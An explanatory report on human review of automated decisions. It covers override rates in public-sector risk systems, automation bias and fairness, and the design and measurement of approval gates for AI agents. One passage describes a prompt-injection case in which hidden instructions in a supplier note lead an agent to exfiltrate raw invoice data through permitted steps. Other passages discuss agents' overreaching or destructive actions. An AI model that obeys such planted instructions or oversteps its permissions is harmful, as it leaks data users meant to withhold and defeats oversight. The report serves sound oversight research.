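Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents reported less careful approval. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types.

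Neither survey used a random sample. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the admissions of carelessness are more convincing than the claims to read everything. The surveys can't show how many dangerous commands these developers would miss, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic's testers were careless only because the projects weren't theirs.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents to public software projects, rather than relying on self-reports. Over about seven months in 2025, the reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

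Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. If so, it was reasonable to approve more of their work. The reviewers were also examining finished code rather than answering prompts in the middle of another task, so their work is closer to that of the letting company's employee. That employee might also approve more of the agent's rejections each month without knowing whether the agent has improved or their own reviews have got worse.

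## Whether human sign-off changes automated decisions

If the letting company's employee changes ten of the agent's 300 rejections, the review has had some effect. But the ten changes may be mistakes, or they may all favour applicants who remind the employee of themselves. How often reviewers change a recommendation therefore doesn't show whether the changes make decisions more accurate, and decisions that are accurate on average can still be unfair to some people.

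Public authorities have combined scores with human sign-off for much longer than companies have used AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from job centres, police stations, prisons and courts. Their software is often a questionnaire with a weight for each answer. Much like the letting company's employee, the official who signs off receives a machine's recommendation about somebody else and can depart from it.

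### How often officials override a score

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a score to sort unemployed people into three groups, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The score was based on 24 pieces of information. Eight of these, including age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. About two-thirds of people went into the middle group, which received the most help. About 30% went into a group for those with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and local centres could offer them little.

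According to early statistics, clerks rejected the computer's result in just under one case in 100. They had too little time, and they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

Spain's police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software estimates the risk of further violence on a five-level scale. The level helps determine her protection, which can include regular patrols past her home. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers keep the software's level in 95% of cases, a figure it takes from a 2014 study. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York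 Times article published in The Star, also gives a figure of about 95%.

Both figures describe the older version of VioGén. Spain introduced VioGén 2 in October 2024, and its Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) announced that a new police protocol for it would apply from 1 July 2025. The new software can't label a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her.

Catalonia's prisons use the RisCanvi algorithm to estimate, among other things, an inmate's risk of reoffending. Staff use the result in decisions about parole, short releases and transfers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 psychologists, social workers and other professionals use it every day. About 100 of them act as validators, who check whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. An official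 in the Catalan justice department said the validators' decision matches the algorithm's result "in 95% of cases, if not more".

Canadian prison staff seem to disagree with their software far more often. According to a statement on openparliament.ca (2023), the custody rating scale matches an offender's final security level 75% of the time.

| System | Recommendation | Share that officials change | Basis of the figure |
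|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Group that determines available help | Just under 1% | Early statistics |
| VioGén, Spain | Risk of further violence | About 5% | A 2014 study; a similar figure in the press in 2025 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Risk of reoffending and other incidents | 5% or less | An official's estimate |
| Custody rating scale, Canada | Prison security level | 25% | A statement in parliament in 2023 |

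These figures are too rough for a ranking. But in the three European systems, officials with the formal power to disagree seldom used it.

### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

A careful reviewer with an accurate system and a careless reviewer with a poor one can have the same override rate. Suppose two letting companies each process 300 recommendations, and the employee at each changes six of them:

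| | Accurate agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 60 |
| Changes that correct a mistake | 5 | 4 |
| Changes that create a mistake | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 58 |

Both override rates are 2%, but the catch rates are 83% and 7%. To calculate a catch rate, a company has to know which recommendations were wrong, and the override rate doesn't contain that information.

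For a yes-or-no decision, the gain from review is simple to write down:

```
change in accuracy = (mistakes corrected − mistakes created) / all decisions
```

Human review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. The gain also can't exceed the share of recommendations changed, so a reviewer who changes 1% of them can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

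That limit matters for RisCanvi. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, found that the full version gave a high-risk label to only 27.7% of inmates who later reoffended violently, and to 9.9% of those who did not. The audit puts reoffending at roughly 5%. At those rates, among 1,000 inmates, the software would miss 36 of the 50 who reoffend and wrongly label 94 others as high risk, making 130 errors. If validators changed 50 results and every change was right, 80 errors would remain.

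This calculation is only an illustration, because the official's 95% estimate is older than the audit and covers several kinds of risk. Many of the errors may also be impossible for anyone to correct, since psychologists can't foresee every crime either. But it does show that occasional corrections by staff could not make up for most of the score's errors.

Evidence from Poland suggests that job centre clerks accepted the results of profiling software without necessarily approving of it. Clerks accepted more than 99% of the results, but in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. The national audit office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided what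 data it used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

VioGén's override rate is also hard to interpret because officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it alone and appeared in the statistics as agreeing. The restriction is a reasonable safeguard against leaving a woman unprotected, but it means the 95% figure overstates how often officers thought the software was right.

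People can also influence a score before the software calculates it. One VioGén question is whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, which leaves much to the officer's judgement. A Polish clerk had to choose one of 22 set answers for someone's main obstacle to finding work. An official who expects a certain result may choose the answers that produce it and so have no reason to override the score.

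The New York Times found that dozens of women whom VioGén had rated at no risk or low risk were later murdered. In a poster on the system, Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues give the risk levels of 81 women murdered between 2007 and 2016 after an earlier report to the police. Sixty-four were at the two lowest levels. These findings don't necessarily mean that officers should have overridden the scores.

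But about 85% of the more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024 were at those levels. From 2013 to 2015, the share of cases that ended in murder rose with the risk level, from 0.01% to 0.32%, so the score did carry information. An officer would have had to pick out a very small number of women from tens of thousands whose records looked much the same.

Martínez Garay and colleagues also show that whether a risk score justifies acting depends on the action. Since 2019, VioGén has had a separate scale for the risk of murder, which flagged about 11,000 cases at any one time in 2024. If courts jailed the man in every flagged case, they would detain about 846 men for each murder prevented. Extra police protection for the same women would be much easier to justify. A judge who reads the warning and decides against detention has exercised judgement, but the decision isn't counted as an override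 because the score stays the same.

Outsiders can't determine how good the officers' judgement is. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

An override rate also leaves out people without a valid assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 inmates were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time. Either staff hadn't done one yet or it had expired after six months.

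### Whether the changes make decisions more accurate

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer, and often nobody does. The letting company never learns whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, adds that in hiring, the company that makes a system and the employer that uses it may disagree about what a fair result is. Without an agreed right outcome, it's difficult to show that a machine led a reviewer away from it. The analysis concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias.

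Researchers also have to choose a comparison. Comparing people who use software with people working alone shows whether the software helps them, but testing whether human sign-off helps requires comparing the reviewed decisions with the software's own. The same experiment can show that the software improves people's decisions and that their review makes the software's decisions worse. This would happen if people were right 70% of the time alone, the software 85%, and people using the software 80%.

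Courts are one of the few places where researchers have tested human review of automated recommendations on real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a score that estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. The judge saw the score and its recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. On average, seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions, according to results published in 2023.

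Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed the same trial for accuracy. They found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's bail decisions. The recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge, so human judgement was worth keeping in this case. The trial covers one county and a fairly simple score, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would do against a stronger system.

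A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging about people's ability to notice errors. Staff screening calls about possible child abuse or neglect saw a risk score for each case, but a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when the fault had distorted it, and they overrode many of the wrong ones.

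The screeners had good grounds for doubt because they had information from the caller and could look at the family's records. A reviewer who sees only a name and a recommendation has nothing to check the recommendation against. The study doesn't establish that the final decisions were right, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. But it is strong evidence that people doing their ordinary work don't always defer to a machine.

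A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination fell short most clearly in tasks where people had to make a decision, and did better in tasks where they created something, such as a text. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to lower the result when the AI was better.

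Those results are averages over many kinds of task, from experiments with systems older than today's, but they fit the two field studies fairly well. The Allegheny screeners knew things that the faulty scores didn't reflect. Someone who has the same information as a more accurate system, and can't tell when it is wrong, will replace some right answers with wrong ones.

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested how people use a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants read the main facts about a released prisoner and predicted whether that person would return to prison for a new crime within two years. They could revise their prediction after seeing the algorithm's. Some participants came from an online platform for paid tasks. Others were students or practitioners of data science,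 criminology or social work, and a few used RisCanvi in their jobs.

Predictions became slightly more accurate with the algorithm's help, and participants moved their estimates towards the algorithm's. Those with relevant training or experience did better than people from the online platform. In later group discussions, the professionals didn't want a fully automated system, but they valued the algorithm for training, consistency and checking difficult cases.

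This is evidence that the software helps people, but it doesn't show that people improve on the software, which is the harder comparison. The answers also didn't affect anyone's freedom, and Portela and colleagues acknowledge that participants in such experiments may behave differently from officials whose decisions have consequences.

They also describe two earlier experiments that show how much feedback matters. In 2018, people recruited online predicted reoffending better than COMPAS, a disputed American risk score, but they were told after each prediction whether the person had reoffended. In a 2020 follow-up, people who received no feedback did worse than the algorithm. Most reviewers, like the letting company's employee, don't get this feedback.

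Reviewers can also perform worse when the system they review improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters using AI of different quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was of higher quality, an effect Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". A company that upgrades its agent therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as before.

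### Whether the changes make decisions fairer

Review can reduce mistakes while making decisions less fair. Suppose the letting company's agent wrongly rejects 20 applicants with local surnames and 20 with foreign ones, out of 150 in each group. The employee then approves ten of the rejected applicants with local surnames and two of those with foreign ones. Wrong rejections fall from 40 to 28, but applicants with foreign surnames are now nearly twice as likely as those with local ones to be wrongly rejected.

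The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with recruitment and lending professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct an unfair system. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Human oversight therefore didn't reliably stop discrimination, though legislators expect it to.

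People may also follow a recommendation more readily because it fits a stereotype they already hold, which researchers call selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

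Selective adherence did not appear when the experiment was repeated with Dutch civil servants. The repeat took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to the danger. It is too early to conclude that selective adherence is a fixed habit of all reviewers, or that the effect of a scandal lasts.

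Letting officials correct a score can also introduce prejudice. One of RisCanvi's creators told AlgorithmWatch that prison staff would assess an Afghan inmate differently if he was illiterate than if he was an industrial engineer, whatever the software's result. He gave this as an example of how professionals avoid bias, but a less educated inmate with the same record might consider it biased.

Dribia Data Research found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in most results of RisCanvi's full version. In the shorter screening version, the score more often missed the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. The audit covered only the algorithm, so it can't show whether the validators reduce these differences or add others.

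The direction of the changes can help show whether they made the system fairer. In the Canadian figures, staff gave Black offenders a lower security level than the scale suggested in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%, so on balance the changes moved Black offenders to lower security. To judge fairness, one would also need the figures for other offenders and some measure of whether the scale had rated Black offenders too high.

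VioGén may protect women born outside Spain less well. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that these women were overrepresented in the system, as expected given surveys showing that they suffer more violence. But they were most overrepresented at the lowest risk levels and in inactive cases. Between 2015 and 2021, the per-capita rate of murders after an earlier report was about five times as high for foreign-born women as for Spanish-born women.

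Spain's security ministry explained foreign-born women's lower risk levels by saying that they report fewer new assaults after the first one. Martínez Garay and colleagues suggest that these women may suffer just as many but go back to the police less often. An officer who suspected this could have raised the level, but the override rate was 5%, so officers can't have done so for many women.

The most favourable evidence on fairness comes from a recent study by Kaya and Bogers of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, software has shown recruiters a list of recommended candidates before they start searching. They can work through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search on their own. The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates.

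Kaya and Bogers measured whether qualified women and men had the same chance of selection. If recruiters contact 20% of the qualified women and 25% of the qualified men, for example, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8. Under a common American rule of thumb, any ratio below 0.8 is unacceptable, though Kaya and Bogers warn that this rule may not suit Europe.

Recruiters who searched alone produced fairer lists than the software did, and their lists became fairer the more they deliberated. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first assessed the software's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. This combination was fairer than either the recruiters or the software alone, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues did not find that combinations performed better than both on average.

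Recruiters decided whether to use the list for each vacancy, so the study wasn't randomized. They often based that choice on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, and the vacancies where they used the list may differ from the rest in other ways. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, and one of the researchers works there. Still, the study was large and took place in real working conditions, which makes it one of the better pieces of evidence that people can improve fairness.

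The Jobindex finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because the recruiters at Jobindex didn't only react to advice but also looked for candidates the software had left out. The search results also hid names, photographs, dates of birth and gender, which removed the most obvious cues for prejudice. The letting company's employee sees only the applicants the agent proposes to reject, and so can't look for those it ranks too low to mention.

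Hiding names has limits. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study in which software gave human decision-makers lists balanced between men and women. The lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in those where the decision-makers had strong preferences.

### Reviewing the work of language models

Most of these systems produce a number or a category. An agent built on a language model can also write a fluent explanation of why it recommends rejecting an applicant, which may make a mistake harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's polished style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

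People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, an effect called anchoring. Participants in the RisCanvi experiment made their own prediction first, but most approval prompts show the recommendation first, so employees have less chance to form their own opinion. Kaya and Bogers cite recent work that found biased job recommendations from language models can change and narrow people's decisions.

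Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to grow. They apply an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation, that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so become less able to step in when the machines fail. An employee who has assessed tenants for ten years may recognise a forged payslip at once, but someone who has only ever approved an agent's recommendations may never learn how. Mitchell and colleagues also see a possible feedback loop. Developers train language models on people's responses, so careless approvals could reinforce a model's mistakes.

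Much of this is a prediction based on research on other tools. Studies of essay writing and programming don't measure how many wrong rejections a letting agent would catch. Kaya and Bogers note that few studies have measured how fair people, AI and the two together are in comparison, even in recruitment. Their own study concerns an algorithm that scores CVs against job advertisements. It would be unwise to apply the override rate for a Spanish police questionnaire to an AI agent that gives written reasons for its decisions.

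### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines rules that allow public bodies to use algorithms if a person supervises them. Drawing on evidence of this kind, Green argues that people mostly can't do what these rules expect, such as spotting errors and correcting bias. Green concludes that the rules offer false reassurance and that governments can use them to justify algorithms they shouldn't use at all.

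Green's other objection is that human sign-off misplaces blame. When a decision goes wrong, the agency can point to the employee who signed it, even though that employee had little influence over the result, while the people who chose, built and paid for the system escape scrutiny.

In Spain, a formal human role can exempt a system from required supervision. A 2015 law requires Spanish authorities to arrange supervision, including audits, for fully automated administrative actions. VioGén falls outside that rule because an officer signs off on the score. Eticas argues that VioGén should have independent audits anyway, because officers leave its score unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas also says it is unclear who is responsible for the level of protection a woman receives.

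RisCanvi raises a similar problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. Judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker, so an inmate would find it very hard to challenge the algorithm's result. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole for these cases".

Polish clerks had reason to fear blame too, because they had to be ready to defend overriding the score to a supervisor but could refer to the computer if they accepted it. Incentives like these can make it sensible for clerks to accept scores without providing any oversight.

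A good reply to Green is that people sometimes know things the system doesn't, as the Allegheny screeners did. An applicant may explain on the phone that the old payslip came from a job they have since left. Better reasoning would not give the agent that fact. This reply justifies review only where the reviewer has such information or can get it, so it does not justify sign-off by an employee who is given only a name and a button to click.

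Human involvement may also be worthwhile even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argue that the main reason to involve a person is to keep the controller accountable for the decision. A person who has considered the case can give reasons and answer for them, and the person affected has somebody to argue with.

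That argument is partly persuasive, because a rejected applicant might well prefer a decision that someone can defend over a slightly more accurate one that nobody can. But accountability requires a reviewer who understands the decision well enough to explain it. If the employee can only repeat that the software recommended rejection, the applicant has nobody who can defend the decision, and Green's objection about blame still applies.

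A third reply is that much existing review is poor but doesn't have to be. The evidence gives this some support. Participants with relevant training made better predictions than the general public in the RisCanvi experiment, and Danish recruiters produced fairer lists when they deliberated more. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish-language study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. It recommends giving people a larger role and reserving some public decisions for human judgement. Because the study relies on laws, technical assessments and official documents, it can identify weaknesses in the two systems but can't measure how much a better-designed review would achieve.

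Dribia Data Research trained a new version of RisCanvi's algorithm and estimated that, without raising more false alarms, it would correctly label 10 to 20 percentage points more of the inmates who go on to reoffend. Validators who change at most 5% of results would struggle to match that improvement. A public body with a limited budget might therefore do more good by replacing a weak score than by hiring more people to check it. It could then assign its existing reviewers to cases where they are likely to have information the score doesn't include.

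Green and the defenders of oversight disagree less about remedies than about the diagnosis. Lazcoz and de Hert accept that human intervention doesn't solve everything. They want controllers to use the data protection impact assessment to gather evidence that review works, and to keep checking it while the system is in use. Green would require proof earlier and in public. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show that the proposed oversight works.

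## How to design and test a gate so that review has an effect

Green would require public bodies to prove that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. A company can apply the same standard to its confirmation gate by testing how many harmful actions its reviewers stop. The result depends on what the approval prompt shows, when it appears and how many other prompts the reviewer has to answer. Researchers have tested some of these design choices on people who approve agents' actions, while others are recommendations from regulators and researchers who have not tested them themselves.

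### Showing what an action would do

Most approval prompts show only the next tool call, and users want to see more. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, nearly all participants were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. A preview would probably have satisfied them, but they might still have missed a mistake in it. A preview also doesn't help much if the problem arose several steps earlier.

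*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only the totals. The agent reads a supplier's note with hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing about the request itself is wrong. But if the user approves it, the auditor receives the data that the user wanted to withhold.

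This could also happen at the letting company. Its agent is allowed to read references, add notes to an applicant's file and rank applicants by those notes. If a reference mentions a disability and the agent repeats it in a note, the ranking may depend on health data, even though the company allowed each step.

A complete log would contain the evidence, but the reviewer would have to find it among all the other steps. Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that puts the evidence together, based on four principles:

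1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record of what the agent did and not from the agent's own description.
3. State the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one place.
4. Link that statement to the steps that support it, and show any gaps in the evidence.

In the invoice example, the prompt shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then decides whether sending it would break the restriction. The software can show this because it tracks which files the agent used to create each new one.

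Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, 20 per version. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
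| Those, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information around the consequence reduced harmful approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, but this could be chance. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues put the effect between a 19.7-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fullest versions.

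With the more informative prompts, reviewers also took about twice as long to answer as with the short description, and they wrongly stopped more harmless requests. Participants may have been unusually suspicious because half of the requests were harmful. The study is therefore good evidence for showing reviewers the user's restriction and the relevant history, but only weak evidence for the particular layout.

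The participants also saw only correct statements, whereas real tracking software makes mistakes. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues then let it block actions without a person, using two small language models as agents. Harmful actions went through in 13 of 240 attacks, down from 110, and the agents completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. But when the software had incomplete records and blocked all uncertain cases, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person instead. They also warn that reviewers may trust a confident but wrong statement, though they haven't tested this yet.

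### Approving plans and setting rules in advance

A company can reduce the number of prompts by asking users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans.

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. They don't test it. At the letting company, an employee could compare ten applicants for the same flat and notice that the agent had counted one applicant's savings but ignored another's. This would work only if the employee could see the files.

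Users can also set rules before the agent starts, which Yan did test. In the experiment with the simulated assistant, a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information). This reduced prompts per person from 18 to 10.9. But the share of overreach that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who reviewed every action, and the rules didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

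They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan compared the three designs as a whole, so it's unclear why this group approved more at the prompts. The result is still a good reason not to assume that people who write their own rules are better protected.

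The letting company could set firm rules itself. For example, ordinary code could block any refusal based on a payslip more than three months old, whatever the employee or the agent thinks of the application.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the recommendation

To counter anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues recommend pre-commitment, where the reviewer records their own decision before seeing the agent's. At the letting company, the employee would read the documents, choose "accept", "reject" or "ask for more", and write a reason. The screen would show the agent's recommendation only after that, and if it differed from the employee's choice, the employee would look again.

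A reason the employee writes before seeing the agent's recommendation is more convincing than one written afterwards, because the employee can't copy it from the agent. The main drawback is the time the employee needs to assess the whole file. The agent can still collect the documents and provide a second opinion, but it no longer saves the company the work of deciding.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers choose when, or whether, to see the agent's output, and asking them questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such interruptions, which researchers call cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making. That finding doesn't establish how well these questions would work in an agent's approval prompts after a reviewer has handled hundreds of cases. Mitchell and colleagues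 acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

### Staging actions so that people can undo them

Software can let an agent work on a provisional copy instead of stopping it at every step. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. YoloFS also takes snapshots, so the agent can see what each command changed and go back if something went wrong.

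In a test of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and needed fewer responses from the user.

This is strong evidence that staging can limit damage to files. It doesn't show how many users would notice the remaining damage in the final review, and this matters because someone who accepts every change without looking gets little benefit from staging. Staging also can't recall information that has left the computer, such as a password leaked by an agent.

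If the letting company delays its refusals so that an employee can recall a mistaken one, it also has to keep the flats available during the delay. The delay only counts as a review if someone opens the files.

### The AEPD's measures

The AEPD advises controllers to decide which actions need human approval when they design an agent. It recommends checkpoints for high-impact and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work or choosing a delivery route twice the median length. A fixed list of dangerous tools would miss many of these unusual cases, because the tool may be harmless in normal use. The AEPD also tells controllers to consider whether they need a way to reverse an agent's actions, for example when the agent can change personal data.

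The AEPD's guidance describes escalation paths for problems that arise between checkpoints. Automated monitoring checks for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool, and hands control to a person when the situation is risky, uncertain or abnormal. For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests the four-eyes principle, which means that two people check the decision.

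The AEPD reports no experiments on these recommendations, but it advises controllers to audit regularly whether human supervision works. It also warns them against "security theatre", meaning accumulating measures without evidence.

### Second reviewers and limits on workload

Two reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60% of harmful actions and either can stop an action, together they catch 84%. But reviewers often overlook the same things, and Anthropic's testers did worse than usual on the commands that the classifier had missed. Adding a second reviewer also means that more harmless actions are stopped. If each independently stops 3% of them, the pair stops nearly 6%.

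The EDPS recommends that the reviewers work independently and that the organisation has a way to settle disagreements. For the letting company, a second reviewer would make most sense for serious decisions such as ending a tenancy. One employee could check the documents while the other speaks to the tenant, so they don't both rely on the agent's summary.

Research gives some support for limiting reviewers' workload, but not for any particular number of cases. Turan only simulated tired reviewers, and the fall in the catch rate among Anthropic's testers may have causes other than fatigue. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's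 output is approved.

At ten minutes each, an employee could review 36 applications in six hours. The company has to measure for itself whether the thirty-sixth gets the same attention as the first.

### How to measure a gate

To evaluate a gate, a company needs both the catch rate and the wrongful-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless actions that reviewers stop. The catch rate is not enough because a reviewer who stops everything has a perfect one. At the letting company, a wrongful rejection means that the employee stops a sound refusal, not that the company turns down a suitable applicant.

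Real harmful actions are often too rare for an audit to measure how many of them reviewers catch. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%. If 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a 10% random sample will contain two on average, and about one sample in eight will contain none.

Companies can solve this by planting test cases with a known right answer, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. The letting company could invent an applicant whose file includes a two-year-old payslip, or someone else's credit report. The software must not send an email or change a real record when a reviewer approves a test case. Employees should know that the company runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The test cases should be rare, because reviewers who expect an error in every other file will read more carefully than usual.

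A handful of test cases is too few to measure the catch rate reliably. If reviewers catch 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. The company should place the test cases at random times during shifts. If the catch rate falls towards the end of a shift, fatigue is a likely explanation, and the company can lower the daily limit.

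Planted cases only test for mistakes that somebody thought of. Later audits can find others if the auditor rechecks decisions the reviewer accepted as well as those the reviewer changed. The auditor should judge each file before learning what the reviewer decided. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

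Time per decision is easier to record but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when cases become more complex. They also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A short review is a reason to look at the planted cases, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because an experienced employee may have become quicker.

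Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. It also stops working if the numbers become targets. For example, an employee who must average ten minutes per file can leave files open without reading them.

### A worked example: 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent requests 10,000 gated actions, of which 20 are harmful. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, stop about 3 and let 17 through. A classifier that catches 89% stops about 18 and lets 2 through. The gate will also stop some of the 9,980 harmless actions.

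The human reviewers' wrongful-rejection rate is assumed to be 3%, close to the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, while its quick first stage alone flagged 8.5%. The last column uses 8.5% to show the effect of a classifier that wrongly blocks more actions.

| | Human reviewers | Classifier | Nervous classifier |
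|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 89% | 89% |
| Wrongful-rejection rate | 3% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Harmful actions let through | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 299 | 40 | 848 |
| Share of stops that were right | 1% | 31% | 2% |

The rates come from different tests, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. But harmful actions are so rare that a gate with even a small wrongful-rejection rate stops more harmless actions than harmful ones.

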